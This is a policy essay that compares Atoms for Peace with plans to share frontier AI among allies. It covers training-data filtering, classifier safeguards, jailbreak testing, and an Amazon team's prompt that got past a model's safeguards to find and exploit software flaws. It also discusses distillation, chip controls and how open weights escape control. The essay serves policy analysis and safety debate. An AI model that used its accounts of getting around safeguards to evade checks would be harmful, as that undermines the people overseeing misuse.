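Several African governments hope to start with small reactors, as the AEC hoped in 1957. Abayomi reports that Rwanda has signed an agreement for units of about 300 megawatts, Ghana has chosen an American design and Kenya is still looking for a supplier. African plans add up to about 15,000 megawatts by the mid-2030s, but the World Nuclear Association's main forecast is for only 1,000 megawatts each in Ghana and Nigeria by 2038. Lassina Zerbo, who chairs Rwanda's atomic energy board, has said that no African country is financially ready to build a plant immediately. A 300-megawatt unit would be very large for Rwanda, whose generating capacity is only several hundred megawatts. Smaller reactors need smaller loans, but their developers still have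 to show that the reactors can produce electricity at a competitive price.

### Bad economics and careless promises

Atoms for Peace failed to deliver electricity mostly for economic reasons. If the United States had paid for small reactors in the 1950s, the recipients would probably have got expensive electricity and depended on foreign fuel and engineers. Spending the same money on dams or oil-fired plants would have served them better.

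American officials can still be blamed for making the promise. By early 1955 Cutler was calling it a cruel deception and Dulles feared it would prove a bluff, yet the government kept publicising atomic power abroad without setting aside money for it. By 1957 the State Department and AEC were warning against "over-selling", and had moved most of their effort in poor countries to training, research and isotopes. It seems more likely that the government enjoyed the credit for the promise and put off working out the cost than that it never meant to keep it. The recipients' scientists were just as hopeful. Usmani recalled that he and his colleagues abroad "went headlong" into nuclear power and ignored the problems of safety and waste.

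Suppliers can more fairly be accused of bad faith in the later disputes over supply, because they could have delivered and chose not to. They often had a serious reason, but their refusals hurt countries that had kept their side of the agreement as well as those that had not.

The United States kept the promises that were cheap and specific. An official could check whether a student had a place at Argonne or a university had received its $350,000. The promise of "abundant" electricity didn't specify how much would be supplied or who had to supply it. Under O'Keefe's plan for AI, the countries that gain most would pay for sharing the benefits, but the plan doesn't set an amount. Forethought's plan would give countries in good standing a tenth of the project's equity, and they could at least hold the project to that share.

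## Can useful AI be shared while the dangerous part is kept back?

Atoms for Peace could rely on measurement because a laboratory can tell whether a uranium sample is enriched above or below 20 per cent. Sharing AI on similar terms requires a way to supply the skills that help a doctor or a tax office without those that help an attacker, and a way to check that the dangerous skills are missing.

In 2026, AI companies tried two ways of holding back a model's dangerous skills. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed hacking material from a model's training before publishing the model. Anthropic left the dangerous skills in its model but stopped most people from using them.

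### Taking the hacking out of training

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and run it. Moonshot tested how often its models could exploit real flaws in software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

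The new training added 57.2 points without the cuts and 47.7 points with them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Percentages understate the cuts' effect a little when scores are this high. The uncut version solved about 9.5 tasks for each one it failed, and the released version about 4.3, so the cuts more than halved the odds of success. But the released version's odds were still more than eight times as high as those of K3, which had solved only one task for every two it failed.

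The likely reason is that hacking is mostly programming. A system that can read a large program, work out how it behaves and write code that runs correctly can already do much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much further training across hundreds of subjects. It scored 65.7 per cent on one test of coding agents, close to the 66.4 per cent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, explains that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the simulated tasks the model practised on, and tried to preserve its general programming skill. Much of the hacking skill seems to have remained as well.

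Stricter filtering might work better. K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. A company that filtered the data from the beginning could remove more. Filtering may also suit dangers that depend on a few particular facts. But biology gives some reason for doubt, because it is hard to filter out a skill that no particular part of the training was meant to teach. Anthropic asked its Mythos 5 model to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The model beat systems built specifically for work on proteins, though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for this task.

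K3 itself is the best evidence on the other side. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test AI models, examined it in July. They report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 never reached the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder connects this weakness with an accusation by Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He says Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model, a practice called distillation. Fable does not answer most questions about hacking, so a model trained on its answers might well have learned its programming skills without learning to hack.

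If that is what happened, it accidentally separated the useful skills from the dangerous ones for a while. But Fable had been available to the public for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, which weakens the explanation. In any case, the separation did not last. Three months later, Moonshot had more than doubled K3's score on its own hacking test, with the hacking material left out.

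A country needs an enrichment plant to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb material. The last 9.5 points of K3.1 Pro's hacking score came from training data, and a government with the weights could add such data itself. Retraining K3 would be expensive because it has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, but it would take more of the same chips that run the model rather than a separate kind of plant.

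### One model under two sets of rules

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable went to the public, and Mythos went to a small group of cybersecurity teams and infrastructure companies with some of the safeguards removed.

The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. In tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, Fable made no progress on attack tasks. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, without finding one. UK AISI made some progress towards one in a short test,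 and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

This is much better evidence for the premise than Moonshot's filtering. Anthropic estimated that the classifiers would interrupt fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, so most people would get nearly everything the model could do.

However, the blocked sessions may matter more than one would guess from their number. Fable at first passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, yet Anthropic says Mythos 5 made its own protein designers about ten times as fast on parts of drug design. A country that joined an allied project to advance its medical research would want this capability, but at launch Anthropic planned to offer it only to a few approved researchers. The company was cautious because someone developing a treatment and someone developing a weapon can ask the same question, and a classifier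 relies mainly on the question.

The method also works only while the supplier runs the model. Classifiers are separate programs, so anyone who had the weights could run the model without them, as Anthropic does when it offers Mythos.

### The discoveries withheld in December

Sometimes the dangerous part is a particular discovery, which is easier to keep back than a skill. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They have not published their methods or the exact discovery dates.

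The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so removing a model's ability to find them would probably mean removing much of the advanced mathematics that scientists and engineers would want from it. A company can keep the finished discovery secret, as URENCO should have done with its centrifuge drawings. But secrecy probably only gains time. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, and they note that other countries have research laboratories too. Both are moving their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, which they had not expected to do for several years.

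The companies are also adding safeguards to keep their models, both those they sell and those they use internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Some honest researchers will probably lose help as a result. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. An allied project would have to decide in advance whether its members learn of a new attack when the host government does, since every member's banks and ministries may depend on the affected cryptography.

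### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable and Mythos, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.

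Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, Fable identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same, and that the method revealed nothing unique to its new model.

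*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that Anthropic had damaged the government's trust by how it responded to concerns about Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but it published its comparison with other models, while the order, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the danger.

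The government restored access to American organisations first. It let a set of them use Mythos again on 26 June, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter seen by Reuters in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. His department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had been working to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

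Under similar pressure, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the model's users.

The episode confirms that a supplier can withdraw AI quickly if it runs the model itself. The United States took decades to recover even part of the reactor fuel it had exported, but Anthropic shut off its models on the day it received the order.

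But the penalty was indiscriminate. The order treated a British university the same as a Chinese army laboratory, and Anthropic could not distinguish foreigners from Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. If companies build such controls, a government could exempt its allies next time, or cut off a single country without disrupting access at home.

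A more serious problem for the AI proposals is that no recipient had broken a rule. Users in every other country lost access because researchers at an American company had found a fault in an American product. In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, Ahmad writes that by several accounts the United States had never before applied such controls to commercial models already in use. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and used it to argue that Europe should have its own AI.

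The interruption was short, and foreign users of Fable got it back at the same time as Americans. Even so, the interruption weakens the premise that the leading group will keep delivering what it promised. Anthropic asked for a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts, for the government to block unsafe models. Foreign governments have at least as much reason to ask for one.

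### What the supplier can still do afterwards

Each of the main ways of sharing AI resembles something the United States did with nuclear technology, but none of the matches is exact.

| Way of sharing | What the supplier can still do | Closest nuclear case | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model on the supplier's computers | Stop it within hours, block topics, change the model, keep records of use | Leased fuel | The recipient holds nothing, so a cut-off takes effect at once |
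| Restricted release of a less guarded model to chosen users | All of the above, for one user at a time | Highly enriched fuel supplied under comprehensive safeguards | Inspectors can weigh fuel, but not what a user has learned or passed on |
| Computing power in the recipient's country | Refuse new chips and support | Sale of a reactor | A reactor needs new fuel, but a chip needs only electricity and can run any model |
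| Downloadable weights | Almost nothing | Training courses and published research | A trained engineer can work in only one place, but anyone can copy a file |

Hosted access gives the supplier more control than a fuel lease did. If Washington had ended the lease, Japan's reactor could have kept running on the fuel it already had. Japan also had its leased fuel tested before delivery, a protection that users of a hosted model don't have. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported in June that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". A country that relied on hosted AI would want the right to test whether it was getting the model it was promised.

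The supplier can also monitor how customers use its models. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days to look for attacks. It says that it does not train models on this data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. This is the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear safeguards, and it detects misuse that no inspector at a reactor could. But if the customer were a foreign health ministry, its questions would be stored on an American company's computers. The supplier also cannot take back answers it has already given, including any that a competitor has used for distillation.

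Chips are much harder to control once they have arrived abroad. O'Keefe suggests, more speculatively, that mechanisms built into the chips could prevent some risky uses. In effect, the chips would need a continuing licence, as a reactor needs fuel. He admits that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would withstand a well-resourced adversary. A government that had seized a data centre could spend as long as it liked trying to defeat them. For now, Washington relies on deciding who gets the chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

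A government that returned a file of model weights could keep a copy. Downloadable weights are therefore more like the plutonium chemistry that France published in 1955, which no later agreement could make secret again, than like fuel sold outright. UK AISI describes the growing hacking capabilities of open models as a "persistent and irreversible" risk.

### If a recipient breaks the agreement

O'Keefe sets the clearest test of a sharing plan, that it should empower recipients and still survive their defection. He worries that a government could break its promises and "still walk away with shared assets", by which he means mainly computing power and model weights. It could then use those assets to build the systems that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

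If a government with all four kinds of access announced that it would train a forbidden model, it would lose hosted access that day, and its approved users would lose Mythos or whatever had replaced it. It would keep its trained engineers, the chips on its territory, which would remain usable for some years, and the weights, which would remain usable indefinitely. Hosted access passes O'Keefe's test for the supplier only because the recipient depends on it completely. The weights fail the test because they empower the recipient.

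A mixture would do better than any single method. The supplier could host its best model and give each recipient the weights of an older one, chosen because it could do little harm. A government that defected would lose access to the best model, but its hospitals and tax offices could keep using the older one. The older model would also protect a government that had done nothing wrong if Washington issued another order like the one in June. Anthropic's customers were in roughly this position that month, since they could switch to its older models, although Anthropic hosted those too. Having the older model would weaken the penalty for defection, and a recipient could train it further. These drawbacks seem acceptable if the arrangement makes governments less eager to build frontier models of their own.

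O'Keefe's list of benefits includes another compromise, dedicated computing capacity for running models. If the supplier or a third country held the machines, a recipient could count on a fixed amount of computing without being able to seize the hardware, though it would still have to trust whoever controlled the data center.

### A threshold instead of a percentage

A sharing agreement also needs a rule for which models are safe to hand over. The usual substitute for an enrichment limit is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stricter rules begin. O'Keefe would have developers test frontier models for specific dangerous abilities before deployment. The international agreement wouldn't cover models that lack these abilities, so each country could treat them as it liked. The rest would need clear rules, though he expects ordinary safeguards and law enforcement to be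 enough in many cases. This makes sense because most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

Measuring the ability is the difficult part. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one attempt out of ten, while the two most capable models in earlier tests had managed six and seven. K3 is therefore over the threshold if it only has to be able to complete the attack, but well below it if it has to succeed more often than not.

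The result also depends a good deal on luck. If K3's true success rate is 10 per cent, it had about a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of failing all ten attempts, and the testers might then have concluded that it could not complete the attack. A model that does fail all ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 per cent, since a model with that rate would fail all ten about 5 per cent of the time (0.74^10). More attempts would narrow the range, but they would not show whether the test resembles reality. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route in. Two laboratories that measure the same uranium sample should get nearly the same answer, whereas the result of an AI test also depends on how skilfully the testers prompt the model.

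Some developers avoid an absolute line and compare a model with what people can already get. Moonshot told Reuters that it did not want to publish weights that would extend the limit of hacking ability. DeepSeek reports that its open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the test that K3.1 Pro took, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above its rival to below it. By this standard Moonshot succeeded. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to jailbreaks, which it proposes to score partly by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools. But each release changes what people can already get, so the line rises to whatever the most careless supplier releases. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent, by contrast, is equally dangerous whether or not another country sells it at 90 per cent.

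Governments would also have to agree on who does the testing. In June the American government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same report, and Anthropic concedes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. China proposed its own rules in October, according to InternetUA. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws automatically. Sorting products by purpose is easier to write into law than a test score, but it does not deal with a general-purpose model that can do both.

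A model can also gain dangerous skills after its weights are delivered, as K3 did in three months of further training, whereas uranium does not become more enriched in storage. Testers who want to know whether weights are safe to publish would have to train the model on hacking or virology themselves and see how capable it becomes. With a hosted model, the supplier can correct a mistake. Within weeks of the Amazon report, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests.

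A threshold therefore looks more useful for deciding how to share a model than for deciding whether to share it. Suppliers could publish the weights of models that would stay well below the threshold even if someone retrained them to cause harm, host stronger models behind classifiers, and reserve unguarded versions for users they have checked. Recipients would have their own copies of the published models but depend on suppliers for access to the rest, so they would have good reason to want a say in where the threshold is set.

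## Can a small group keep its lead and its terms when others also supply?

A country that depends on hosted access to the best models has good reason to keep its promises, but only while nobody else offers something nearly as good. The AI proposals assume that the allied group will stay well ahead and that a country it expels will have no other supplier. The United States once had both advantages in nuclear technology, but its monopoly on weapons lasted only four years, and its near-monopoly on enriched fuel outside the communist countries lasted about twenty.

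### The weapons club

Three countries had nuclear weapons when Eisenhower spoke in December 1953, and two more acquired them over the next eleven years. The table includes only two-stage hydrogen bombs, so it leaves out the simpler Soviet weapon of August 1953.

| Country | First nuclear test | Years behind the US | First hydrogen bomb test | Years behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
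| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 | November 1955 | 3 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 | November 1957 | 5 |
| France | February 1960 | 15 | August 1968 | 16 |
| China | October 1964 | 19 | June 1967 | 15 |

Britain lost access to American work in 1946 and decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. In July 1958 Congress allowed weapons cooperation with allies, but only with those that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. Britain qualified, but France did not. The rule kept the group small for a while, but it also made building a bomb first an ally's best way to get American help.

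In the mid-1960s the United States refused to let the French weapons programme buy the most powerful American computers, which it wanted for designing a hydrogen bomb. This is the closest Cold War precedent for today's controls on AI chips. The refusal probably caused some delay, but it also helped persuade the French government to launch the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry, in 1966. France went ahead alone and tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1968.

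China's supplier, the Soviet Union, promised in 1957 to give it a sample bomb, then withdrew the offer in June 1959. China named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal, and tested a weapon five years later.

Secrecy and refusal may well have slowed all these countries, and a fifteen-year lead would be very valuable to an AI coalition. But the countries with the strongest motives and the most scientists still acquired nuclear technology, and those are the ones an AI coalition would most need to restrain.

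### Sellers with easier terms

The United States was partly responsible for weakening its own position in civilian supply. Until the early 1970s it enriched nearly all the uranium for power reactors outside the communist countries. In July 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission ran short of enrichment capacity, stopped taking new orders and made some existing contracts conditional, including those for reactors that Brazil was planning. Customers turned to URENCO, the French-led company Eurodif and the Soviet Union. By the mid-1980s the American share of the market had fallen to about half.

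Brazil had bought its first power reactor from an American company and also wanted enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the United States would not sell. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply enrichment and reprocessing plants along with up to eight reactors, though it required IAEA inspection of everything it supplied. President Jimmy Carter pressed West Germany in 1977 to drop the enrichment and reprocessing plants from the deal, without success. Only one of the eight reactors had come into operation by 2026, and the German enrichment process never became practical. Brazil's navy meanwhile developed centrifuges in secret, outside the German agreement.

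Argentina's purchase of a reactor a few years later shows the effect of competition more directly. Canada had learned from supplying CIRUS on loose terms in 1956, and it offered Argentina a reactor on condition that all the country's nuclear activities be open to inspection. West Germany and Switzerland offered a reactor and a heavy water plant, and asked for inspection only of what they supplied. Argentina chose their package in 1980 because of the looser terms, although it cost several hundred million dollars more. In 1983 Argentina revealed that it had been building an enrichment plant that no inspector had seen. Canada's terms would have opened that plant to inspection.

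Other sellers also relaxed their terms for customers they wanted to please. In the late 1950s British officials let Israel have about 20 tonnes of surplus Norwegian heavy water without asking for safeguards of their own, and one official preferred not to tell the Americans. France replaced the United States as Tarapur's fuel supplier in 1982. The Soviet Union was often strict, but in 1988 it agreed to sell India two large reactors and to require inspections only at those plants.

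Competition weakened the conditions but did not remove them, and the suppliers partly reversed this by agreeing on common rules. They could do so because the Soviet Union also feared the spread of nuclear weapons and took part from the start. An AI coalition that leaves out China would be more like a suppliers' group without the Soviet Union.

### How far ahead the leaders are

For AI, the most available alternative is an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far such models trail the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of general ability.

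On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading model overall, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the alternative to the group's models would be about six months behind instead of three, and it would come from a company in the group's leading country. The US government could try to forbid such releases, but Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that it considered a ban over the summer and decided against it.

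Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers cannot train models on private questions.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, compared the length of tasks that models can complete and found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It estimated that the longest task a closed model can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so closed models could manage tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If closed models could do twelve hours of skilled work, open models could do about seven. Mozilla also found that the task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At those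 rates open models would catch up in about eleven months, though a trend fitted to so few models could easily fail to continue.

These averages do not show differences between skills, such as K3's weakness at hacking in July. They also compare only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A hidden lead could matter a great deal in a conflict, but the group cannot use a model to gain another country's cooperation unless it is willing to share some of the model's benefits with that country.

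### The chip rule of November

How long the lag lasts depends partly on how many chips Chinese developers can use. American law already required a licence to send them advanced chips, but they could rent time on chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to prevent this. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

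The law firm guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them, far fewer than frontier training uses. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second and take about a century to reach the 10^27 operations at which Forethought's treaty would apply. The limit covers linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid it by dividing one large job among connected sites.

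Enforcement is the harder part. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to know how much the rule will slow Chinese training. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. It now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on. Companies with American parents are exempt if they report their shipments, so an American company can build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

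Ten months earlier, the bureau had moved in the opposite direction. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse to license H200-class chips for China and introduced case-by-case review. The November rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced, along with that rule's export category for model weights. A government planning ten years of computing around American terms has seen three different sets in under two years.

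### What Washington and Beijing offer

On 16 November the US Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies in its American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI in official documents. Each group had to offer a complete package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will show foreign governments a "menu" of these packages, and the companies get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support with a single deal. So far the programme has chosen sellers, and several steps remain before a foreign hospital, for example, has a working system.

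In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June against using the programme to approve deals that the industry would pursue anyway. A government has little reason to accept the allied bargain's conditions in return for something a company is already eager to sell.

Qatar's agreement is a clearer exchange. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. American companies will run 200,000 of them in data centres in Qatar, and Qatar's national AI company may have the other 100,000. Qatar accepts rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and American officials will monitor compliance. The chips have yet to be delivered. The announcement mentions no promise by Qatar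 not to train a frontier model. The conditions protect the chips from China, a narrower aim than the restraint O'Keefe and Forethought want.

The American-led supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica, had fifteen signatories by June, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles separately. Its flagship chip factory, in Israel, was still at the planning stage. In August the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune predicts that the coalition will last because countries that build on American chips, cloud services and models will find switching expensive for decades. That is probably true, but a government that foresees this before signing may decide to keep a second supplier.

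China offers other countries a second supplier and an organisation to join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Pakistan, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among the founders, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). Brazil and Indonesia are also on the new US licence list. The US rule gives the risk of diversion as the reason, but both governments now have another motive to see what China can provide.

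Ahmad reports that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries a total of 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, an average of 1,000 a year. The AEC taught a little over a thousand foreigners in about its first four years, so the Chinese promise is larger but of the same kind, and just as easy to check. So far it is only a promise, and the organisation has signatories but no record of work.

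At the same conference China also promised to provide powerful open-source models to the world, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Companies such as Moonshot, rather than the new organisation, have since supplied them. Any government with enough computers can run K3.1 Pro today without signing anything. American companies also sell hosted models across most of the world, but the shutdown in June showed that foreign customers do not control their access to them.

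### What a country would still accept conditions for

A country that the allied group expelled could download the best open model the same day. It would lose only the difference between that model and the group's newest one. A rough way to price this is:

yearly loss ≈ yearly growth in AI's benefits × lag in years

Suppose a country's economy produces $300 billion a year, and the benefits of AI grow by 1 per cent of that, or $3 billion, every year. A four-month lag would cost it $1 billion a year and a two-year lag $6 billion. The loss would be smaller in a country that needs years to put any new model to use, and much larger if AI began to improve faster.

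Most countries could never afford to train a frontier model. For $1 billion a year, their governments might well promise not to train one, or accept security rules, and even a short lead could be enough for the group to secure those terms. The same offer is much less likely to persuade the few countries that could build a frontier programme, alone or together, and the group needs their restraint most. They would be giving up their insurance against another cut-off, as well as a possible industry.

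Chips are a stronger offer than models, but mainly for countries that want to train their own models. Running an open model takes far fewer chips than training one. K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so at half a byte each it fills about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Eleven H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, can store a copy, and two ordinary eight-chip servers could run it for a ministry. Serving a whole country would take thousands of chips. By withholding chips, the group could keep a country out of frontier training and make its public services slower and more expensive, but it could hardly deprive the country of capable AI.

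In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, thought China probably could not become an alternative supplier of advanced chips soon, because its factories made too few even for Chinese buyers. It also warned that China could compete earlier in chips for running models, which may not need to be the newest, and that the American position would eventually be challenged.

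Help with defence is probably the offer best suited to a short lead. When a new model can find software flaws that no earlier model could, the group could use it to repair its members' banks, power grids and ministries before open models reach the same level. Three months' warning is very useful to anyone who has to replace vulnerable software, and an open model that arrives later cannot provide it. Members would need this help again with every generation of models, so they would have a continuing reason to stay. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos to infrastructure companies is a small version of this. But the United States would have to tell other governments about serious weaknesses early, and those governments could also use the information for attacks.

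Any of these advantages has to last as long as the promise it secures. Forethought's treaty could run until 2045. Eisenhower's offer took almost four years to produce the IAEA and more than fourteen to lead to the NPT, and the American advantage in enriched fuel lasted just long enough to cover both. A lead of three or four months would run out early in such negotiations. The group would have to renew it with each release, for decades, while its customers watched the gap. It might manage this. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users, and describes the long-run gap as a question of economics more than ability.

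An advantage in chips could plausibly last for years, which makes it the better foundation for a treaty that requires real restraint. The group would have to use those years to get its main competitor to apply similar conditions, as the nuclear suppliers eventually did. Otherwise a country that disliked the terms could do what Argentina did in 1980 and pay more to buy from a supplier with looser conditions.
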